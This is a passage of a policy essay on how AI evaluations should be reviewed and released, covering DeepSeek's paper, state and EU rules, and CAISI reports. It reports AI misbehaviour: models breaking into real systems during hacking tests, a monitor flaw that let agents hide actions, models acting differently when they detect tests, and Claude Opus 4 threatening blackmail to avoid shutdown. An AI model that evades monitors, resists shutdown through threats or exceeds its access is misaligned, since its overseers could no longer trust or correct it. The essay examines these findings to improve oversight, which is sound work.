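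DeepSeek also made smaller changes, giving more detail on the kinds of data it had used and describing the model in less human terms, Scientific American reported. In its replies to the reviewers, it denied that R1 had learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models, but accepted that the underlying model had probably absorbed some AI-written text from the web. One reviewer, Lewis Tunstall of the AI company Hugging Face, could not be certain from the paper that the denial was true. He was reassured mainly because other laboratories had found that the same method worked without such copying. They could check this months before the journal finished its review because DeepSeek had already published the weights and method.

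An AI governance researcher thought the review left gaps and wrote a critical commentary for the journal *Discover Artificial Intelligence*, described in *Why Did I Criticize That AI Paper*. The main text of DeepSeek's paper has one sentence on the training data, which states that it all came from the internet. The 83 pages of supplementary material list how many mathematics problems and how much code DeepSeek used, but not where they came from, how the company collected them, or whether they were biased or under copyright. The critic called the safety evaluation very thorough, but objected that it used fixed tests, while real attackers keep changing their approach. The paper also does not discuss who is responsible if the model produces something harmful.

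The last complaint concerns something a technical paper does not need to include. The complaint about data is stronger, because readers who do not know the sources cannot check DeepSeek's account of how it kept test questions out of its training data. *Nature* could have required that information before publication, but evidently accepted the paper without it.

### What the law requires

Three sets of rules cover the largest developers. The European Union's AI Act places duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose "systemic risk", and the European Commission gained the power to enforce these duties in August 2026. Companies can show compliance by following a voluntary code of practice, finished in July 2025. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

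| | EU code of practice | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| What developers must publish | Summaries of their safety framework and model reports, where needed to assess or reduce systemic risk | A safety framework, and a report with each new model that summarises its assessments of catastrophic risk | Much the same as in California |
| What goes to regulators | The framework, a full report on each model before release, and serious incidents | Summaries of risk from internal use, normally every three months, and critical incidents, normally within 15 days | Incidents within 72 hours |
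| Whether outsiders must test or review | Yes, with exceptions | No, but the report must describe any outside evaluators' role | No |

The European code comes closest to requiring outside evaluation. Companies that sign it agree to have independent evaluators test a model unless the model is at least as safe as one already assessed or a proper search finds no qualified evaluators. The full results go to the Commission's AI Office, but the public may see only a summary, so a company could comply without publishing its evaluators' full findings.

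California puts more weight on publication. Its rules apply in full to developers that train models with more than 10^26 calculations and have annual revenue above $500 million. These developers may redact trade secrets and security details, but they must describe what kind of material they cut and why, as far as they safely can, and keep the full text for five years. METR negotiated a similar right to discuss redactions, but in California the company writes the explanation. Developers also may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. The statement "Not yet by a factor of 2" would be hard to judge under that rule, since it was true as far as anyone knows.

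An earlier version of SB 53 would have required annual outside audits, but legislators dropped the requirement. In a reply quoted in thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, says his company argued for a stronger law than the one that passed. The same post says that a leaked draft of a federal bill from Anthropic would override significant parts of state law. If Congress passed something like it, the duties in the last two columns of the table could shrink or disappear.

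None of these rules required METR's October review or a response to it from Anthropic. A US agency, by contrast, must reply in writing to the reviewers of its highly influential assessments.

### Whether outside evaluations change anything

The best evidence on how companies respond comes from the Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published in November 2026. Stephen Casper and three colleagues collected 449 reports by government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations, dating from March 2023 to August 2026. Of the 1,120 findings in these reports, the team classed 211 as adverse findings about an identifiable model or developer that might point to a safety hazard, and 179 of those met the team's criteria for significant risk.

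For 154 of the 179, or 86%, they found no specific and proportionate response that the company had publicly documented. They also found that policymakers had taken up 40 of the 211 findings, and only one case led to binding action.

The figure probably overstates how often companies ignore outsiders. A company counted as responding only if it made a specific change, such as a new safeguard, and publicly credited the change to the finding. A developer that quietly fixed a problem the same week would count among the 154, as would one that had already planned the fix or had good reason to think the finding was wrong. But the public cannot tell those companies from the ones that did nothing.

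Outside reviews can affect a company's own assessment, because a company that expects detailed questions has a reason to check its draft more carefully. In March 2026, METR (2026) published reviews of two versions of Anthropic's report on its model Opus 4.6, one from 11 February and a later one that the company sent on 3 March and was expected to publish in similar form. According to the full review (METR, 2026), METR had also seen five passages that Anthropic withheld from the public version and had asked the company more than two dozen questions.

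Preparing for an outside review can itself uncover problems. In July 2026 Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of hacking tests for cases in which its models had broken into real systems, and found three. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the search had missed a set of transcripts, which staff noticed only in August while gathering material for METR. They contained a fourth incident, from January. Before METR had read any of the material, the company widened its search to about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that a first scan flagged, and found no other incidents as severe.

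The review of OpenAI's system for monitoring its own AI agents led to more direct changes. Over three weeks, one researcher from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, found a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions. They also found that OpenAI was not monitoring its reinforcement learning runs, in which a model is trained by trial and error. OpenAI has since said it monitors all such runs for its most capable models and has patched every vulnerability affecting the safeguards it uses in production. According to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, the two nonprofits had not verified the fixes.

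## Which release rules would suit AI evaluations

Outside reviewers of AI companies negotiate their terms with each company separately. US government testers already have a general rule on review before release, the Peer Review Bulletin, which the Office of Management and Budget issued in 2004. The bulletin predates government tests of chatbots but may still cover them.

### Does the Peer Review Bulletin cover a CAISI evaluation?

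The May 2026 report on DeepSeek V4 is a good test case. The table applies the Bulletin's questions to it in order.

| Question | Answer for the V4 report |
|---|---|
| Does it contain scientific information? | Yes, test scores and a statistical model |
| Does it state an official view? | Almost certainly, since it names no authors whose personal opinion it could be |
| Did the agency distribute it to the public? | Yes, on NIST's website |
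| Is it influential? | Probably |
| Is it an assessment? | Partly |
| If so, is it highly influential? | Probably |

If Senator Budd was right that CAISI's reports helped American businesses avoid unsafe Chinese models, the agency could hardly claim the reports were not influential.

The nine benchmark scores look like the results of a single study, which needs only basic review. But CAISI combined 16 benchmarks and 35 models to conclude that V4 was "about 8 months" behind, using a statistical model and its own judgment about weights. The Office of Management and Budget lists "technology assessments" as an example of a scientific assessment, and this conclusion comes close to being one. If it counts as one, it would fall under the strict tier if it were controversial or of significant interest to other agencies, whatever its economic effect. DeepSeek's own benchmarks gave a much smaller gap,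 and a month later the president gave the Treasury, the NSA and CISA a role in testing models.

Three exemptions might apply. The exemption for national security covers only cases in which review would "interfere with the need for secrecy or promptness", so a sensitive subject is not enough. Classified tests of hacking ability would qualify easily. The V4 report would not, because CAISI published it and anyone could download the model. The exemption for urgent health and safety findings could cover a warning that a model's safeguards had failed, but is unlikely to cover an estimate of how far China lags behind.

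The third exemption covers findings that an agency releases while deciding an individual case, such as whether to license a product. The US does not license AI models, but the Commerce Department might try to use this exemption if it published test results to justify an export control. Even then, the Bulletin calls for peer review if the agency considers such review practical and the finding is novel or likely to set a precedent.

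The Bulletin does not cover developers' system cards or the DualChem scores that Scale AI published unless an agency bases an official finding on them.

The V4 report therefore probably needed at least the basic level of outside review. Nobody can enforce this, and the Bulletin requires nothing of CAISSI while it publishes no evaluations. The Bulletin also lets the head of the budget office's regulatory branch approve an alternative procedure for a whole group of reports at once, so CAISSI could ask for one designed for model tests.

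### How testing a model differs from assessing a chemical

Such a procedure would have to deal with five problems that climate and health agencies rarely face in the same form.

- Developers replace models within months. Only three months separated the export controls on Mythos 5 from the release of Mythos 5.1.
- Some findings help attackers, while a report on PFNA is little use to a poisoner.
- Secret test questions lose their value once people share them. Max Fenkell of Scale AI told FedScoop that models "overfit" to widely distributed tests. NIST launched a programme in July 2026 that tests models on sequestered data, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*.
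- Few experts are independent of the developers. Outside evaluators face a "lopsided power dynamic" with the companies they assess, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026).
- A model may behave differently when it detects a test. Rats do not behave better because they know they are in a study.

AI testers can repeat most tests in days, an advantage over the Japanese and Korean teams who needed years to repeat the phone study. But repeating a test can only confirm the score, not what the score means. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR that it is "very difficult" to ensure that results are informative beyond the settings tested. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford University, said that results become less reliable as testers move from single models to groups of agents working together.

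### Full review before release

Testers could handle AI evaluations like chemical assessments and publish nothing until outside specialists had examined the draft and had their questions answered. The best argument for this is that buyers and officials act on the first version they see. A reviewer of the V4 report could have asked about PortBench's partial credit before anyone relied on the scores.

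The main objection to waiting for review is that the model may be gone before the review ends. Suppose a testing centre finds that a new model often obeys instructions that attackers have hidden in web pages. The centre expects the developer to replace the model in four months, but a full review would take six. Businesses that act on the warning would save $5 million a month by switching to a rival model if it is correct, and waste $3 million a month if it is mistaken. The centre thinks the finding has an 80% chance of being right and that review would have a 50% chance of catching a mistake. It values the credibility it would lose in a retraction at $30 million.

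The early-release rule is to publish if p·B·T is greater than (1 − p)·(H·T + d·C). Here T is four months, not the six a full review would take, because the model will be out of use after four months. The expected benefit of publishing immediately is 0.8 × 5 × 4, or $16 million. The expected cost is 0.2 × (3 × 4 + 0.5 × 30), or $5.4 million. The centre should publish, since a full review would deliver the warning two months too late to be useful.

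If review takes only two weeks, T falls to half a month and the expected benefit of skipping review falls to $2 million, less than the expected cost of $3.3 million. The centre should then wait for review, as long as its reviewers would catch more than about 28% of mistakes. A single *BMJ* reviewer caught almost exactly that share of major errors, so the centre should ask at least two or three people.

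Supporters of full review can also reply that most of the review can happen before the model exists. Testers could choose the benchmarks, weights, settings and method of analysis, then give specialists six months to criticise them without delaying any results. Only the scores would be new when the model arrives. The Bulletin makes this easier because it does not require an agency to repeat an adequate review.

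NIST has taken a step in this direction by publishing its testing advice as drafts for public comment. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* invited comments until 31 March 2026, and the November draft on measuring uplift is still open for comment. Uplift is how much better people do a task with an AI model than with what they already have, such as a search engine. Testers care about it most for harmful tasks, such as making a weapon. The specialists who comment on this general advice could also review CAISSI's own tests, which the public comments do not cover.

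Studies of harmful uplift show why early review matters. According to *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026), existing studies, including some by Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, have too few participants, lack control groups and use inconsistent methods. Suppose 20% of novices can complete a dangerous laboratory task with a search engine, and 40% can with a model. A study with 30 people in each group would fail to detect this doubling about 60% of the time. Researchers would need just over 80 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting it. Reviewers can ask for more participants when they see the plan, but they can do little about a small sample once the study is finished.

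Reviewing the method in advance cannot cover unexpected results. When models in AISI's hacking exercise took actions against real people, nobody had written a plan for analysing that behaviour. Tests also stop being useful, as MMLU-Pro did, and each replacement needs its own review.

Full review before release better suits documents that summarise the whole field, such as the International AI Safety Report, which is written for governments and chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. About 100 experts contribute to it, and a panel nominated by some 30 countries advises on the drafts. The writers decide what the text says, and the panel does not approve a summary line by line as governments do for the IPCC. The first full edition came out in January 2025 and the second in February 2026. Because the report draws mostly on evidence that is already public, readers lose little by waiting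 for the experts' comments. Even so, Bengio's team published two shorter updates between the editions because the field was moving too quickly for an annual report.

### Release with a named reviewer's report

Testers could publish when they are ready, as long as a named outside reviewer's report comes out the same day. Readers would see the finding and the objections together, as they did when the National Toxicology Program published Michael Lauer's criticism with its cell phone study. This would take weeks instead of months because the testers and the reviewer do not have to agree.

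Reviewers need to know what the testers did, but testers often leave out much of it. In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) proposed a standard for reporting tests of whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. They refined its 28 criteria with 23 experts from governments, companies, universities and civil society. Under the standard, testers should report, for example, the exact version of the model, which safeguards were on, how hard they tried to get its best performance, how human experts scored, and how long staff had to interpret the results before release. They should also say in advance which scores would "rule in" or "rule out" a dangerous ability.

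The standard covers only how a test is reported, so a poor test can get full marks if the testers describe it honestly. A reviewer still has to judge whether the test was any good.

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) applied the standard to three of the most detailed company reports from spring 2025, which covered OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. All three reports failed to meet the same seven criteria. For example, none included a sample question or stated specifically what evidence would have overturned its conclusions.

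Such gaps can hide the main result. OpenAI reported that o3 scored 59% on a test of virology troubleshooting, the same as its older model o1, but it had used an easier form of the test, with one correct answer to pick. When the test's developer, SecureBio, asked both models to find every correct answer, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. A reader who saw only OpenAI's scores would conclude that o3 was no more dangerous than o1 in this respect. Google's report compared Gemini only with earlier Gemini models. When Reed and colleagues added the scores of human experts, Gemini beat the experts on three of the six tests and roughly matched them on the others.

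The main objection is that the publisher may choose a friendly reviewer. A single reviewer's name can give a report more authority than it deserves, especially when the reviewer needs the company's permission to see the next model.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) borrows several solutions to this problem from other industries. Auditors would disclose financial ties to the companies they audit. Standard contracts would stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor, and people would have to wait before moving between companies and auditors. A new body would oversee the auditors and could withdraw their accreditation, much as the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board oversees those who audit US companies' accounts. Several of the paper's authors work for organisations that would probably do the audits, such as METR and Apollo Research, so they have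 an interest in the market growing, but they also know better than most people what companies refuse to show.

Brundage and colleagues also propose four levels of assurance, which tell readers how much an auditor could check. The first level matches the best current practice. At the second, which they recommend as the next goal for the most advanced companies, auditors see more private information and rely less on what the company tells them. The top two are not yet feasible, and an auditor could rule out serious deception by the company only at the highest. If reviewers stated the level in every report, readers would know that a level-one review depends heavily on the company's honesty.

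A reviewer must also be free to publish. SecureBio has released its own reports, separately from the developers, on models it tested before launch, including GPT-5.5, which suggests that some companies will accept this condition. For an ordinary evaluation of a model that people can already use, the best default seems to be to release the evaluation with a named reviewer's report. The two-week review in the example above would fit this default.

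### Provisional release with a dated review

A testing body could publish immediately, state that no outside specialist has checked the finding, and name the date by which a review will appear. The best argument for this is that some warnings are too urgent to delay even two weeks. For example, AISI's first account of the July incident let other testers check their own exercises for the same faults while AISI was still investigating.

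The objection is that the review may never come, like CAISI's promised account of its V4 method. The Bulletin has a similar weakness because it sets no fixed deadline for a deferred review. Few specialists will also volunteer to review a test of a model that its developer has already replaced.

Giving each finding an expiry date would help. Brundage and colleagues point out that an audit's conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks, because companies keep changing the model and the software around it. They want every finding to list the conditions under which it holds and to lapse automatically when any of those conditions changes. A testing body could also let findings lapse when a review is late. If no review had appeared after 60 days, the body would add a notice saying so at the top of the page, and officials would have to stop citing the finding.

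A late review would still be useful because testers reuse their methods. If a reviewer found in August that PortBench's scoring was faulty, the correction would improve every later evaluation that used the benchmark, even if nobody still used V4.

### Restricted release and a public summary

Some findings are too dangerous to publish in full. Testers could give the complete report to reviewers with security clearance and publish only a summary. The Bulletin similarly allows an agency to hold a confidential review before publishing a very sensitive assessment.

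The *Issue Brief* from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, would divide up the results of biological tests by who could see them. The public would get the key findings, the scores on public benchmarks and the limitations of the study. Trusted networks would also see the full methods and a detailed account of the threats the testers had in mind. The model's specific weaknesses and the private data sets would stay private.

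Evaluators can publish a lot about a test while keeping most of its questions secret. Reed and colleagues argue that a single sample question can show readers what a private benchmark measures while preserving most of the benefit of secrecy. For DualChem, which has 600 questions, that would reveal less than 0.2% of the test. Scale AI also published a worrying result without explaining how to make anything dangerous. It found that models usually answered chemistry questions even when they recognised that the questions could serve harmful ends as well as harmless ones.

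Officials or companies could use secrecy to hide embarrassment. When the US government blacked out nearly all of its records on the testing framework, Marcus complained that "Almost nobody knows what's actually in it." The summary is also the part of a report most likely to mislead, as it did in the Reactor Safety Study. And because the government decides who gets a clearance, it could exclude critics from an already small pool of experts.

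One partial safeguard comes from McCaslin and colleagues, who would let a developer omit sensitive details if it gave them to an independent body, such as a government testing institute, and published that body's statement about them. A testing agency could likewise show its withheld details to cleared reviewers from outside government. The reviewers should sign the public summary and state whether the withheld material would make a reader more or less worried, as METR could do for Anthropic's risk report. If they refuse to sign, the agency should have to say so.

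Restriction should therefore apply to particular details, not whole reports, and would not have justified withholding the overall scores in the V4 report.

### Should a reassuring finding face a stricter rule than a warning?

It is harder to show that a model lacks a dangerous ability than that it has one. One well-documented case proves that a model can break into a computer system, but even many failures might only mean that the testers gave it poor tools or too little time, or that it recognised the test.

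If a model behaves well in 400 scenarios and takes every one for real, it could still misbehave in up to about 0.7% of cases, at the usual 95% confidence level. If it recognised 380 of them as tests, only the other 20 show how it behaves when it thinks a situation is real, and its rate of misbehaviour in such situations could be as high as 14%.

The effects of false reassurance may also be harder to undo, especially once anyone can download the model. Companies have an obvious motive to reassure people. McCaslin and colleagues cite the drug company Merck, which obscured data on the heart risks of its painkiller Vioxx for five years. EPA's news release on fracking shows that a government with no product to sell can make a similar mistake.

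Warnings need the same discipline. Tests for "scheming" look for signs that a model is secretly working against people. In July 2025 AISI found that many of these tests relied on anecdotes, had no control conditions and led to exaggerated interpretations, according to Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?* AISI compared them to studies from the 1970s in which excited researchers overestimated chimpanzees' grasp of sign language.

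The best known example came from Anthropic. Its researchers gave models access to the emails of a fictional man who planned to shut them down and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 threatened to expose him, and the story reached Congress. Most coverage did not emphasise that the researchers had set out to make the model commit blackmail and had tried repeatedly. Aengus Lynch, who led the study, said the team wanted a demonstration "as shockingly harmful as possible" to educate people about the risks. That is a reasonable purpose, but the demonstration provides little evidence of how often a model would blackmail someone in an office.

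Exaggerated warnings also weaken later, accurate ones. David Sacks, President Trump's AI adviser at the time, used AISI's criticism to dismiss such tests as "designed to grab headlines". If agencies release warnings with less review, critics will have more mistakes to point to.

A rule that depends on whether a finding is reassuring or alarming would be hard to apply, because readers can disagree about which it is. An eight-month lag would reassure an American official worried about Chinese competition but worry a company that has just built its products on V4.

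Release rules should require different evidence for different claims. Testers who report that a model can do something dangerous should show an example and say how many attempts it took. Testers who report that it can't should state the largest risk their test could have missed and how they checked whether the model recognised the test. Both kinds of report should get the same outside review. If a finding suits its publisher's interests, someone else should choose the reviewers, whether the finding is a warning or a reassurance.

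### Why governments and developers need different rules

A government tester may want its own country's companies to look good and foreign rivals to look bad, and it may depend on developers for access. Its political superiors can also stop it from publishing. The Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) contrasts CAISI with the federal agency that crash-tests cars, publishes the data and sets safety standards.

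So far, CAISI's more common failure has been not publishing at all, which a rule on peer review would not fix. A publication deadline would fix it, such as the 12 weeks in the British protocol for government social research. The centre could also list every model it had tested, with the date, even when the results were classified. Readers would then know if it was publishing only its reports on Chinese models. To keep officials from choosing friendly reviewers, CAISI could have an independent body pick them, which the Office of Management and Budget already allows.

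Developers rarely stay silent about models they are selling, so the greater risk is that they present results favourably and in a hurry. McCaslin and colleagues note that companies produce model reports on aggressive commercial schedules, which makes errors more likely. Dramatic warnings can also serve a company by advertising how powerful its model is.

But a developer has more control over the timing of a review than a government does. A government tester who studies a model already on sale has to weigh every week of review against the harm the model may be doing. A developer can delay the launch until the review is finished, so no customer is exposed in the meantime. The delay may lose the company sales to a faster rival, so it is unlikely to wait unless its rivals have to wait too.

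The argument is weaker for models that a company already uses internally, because these can cause harm before any launch, for instance by speeding up work on more dangerous models or by escaping their limits. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to examine internal use, security and how companies make decisions, as well as the products they sell. An internal model has no launch to delay, so a company would have to review the model's risks on a fixed schedule and publish a provisional warning if it found something urgent.
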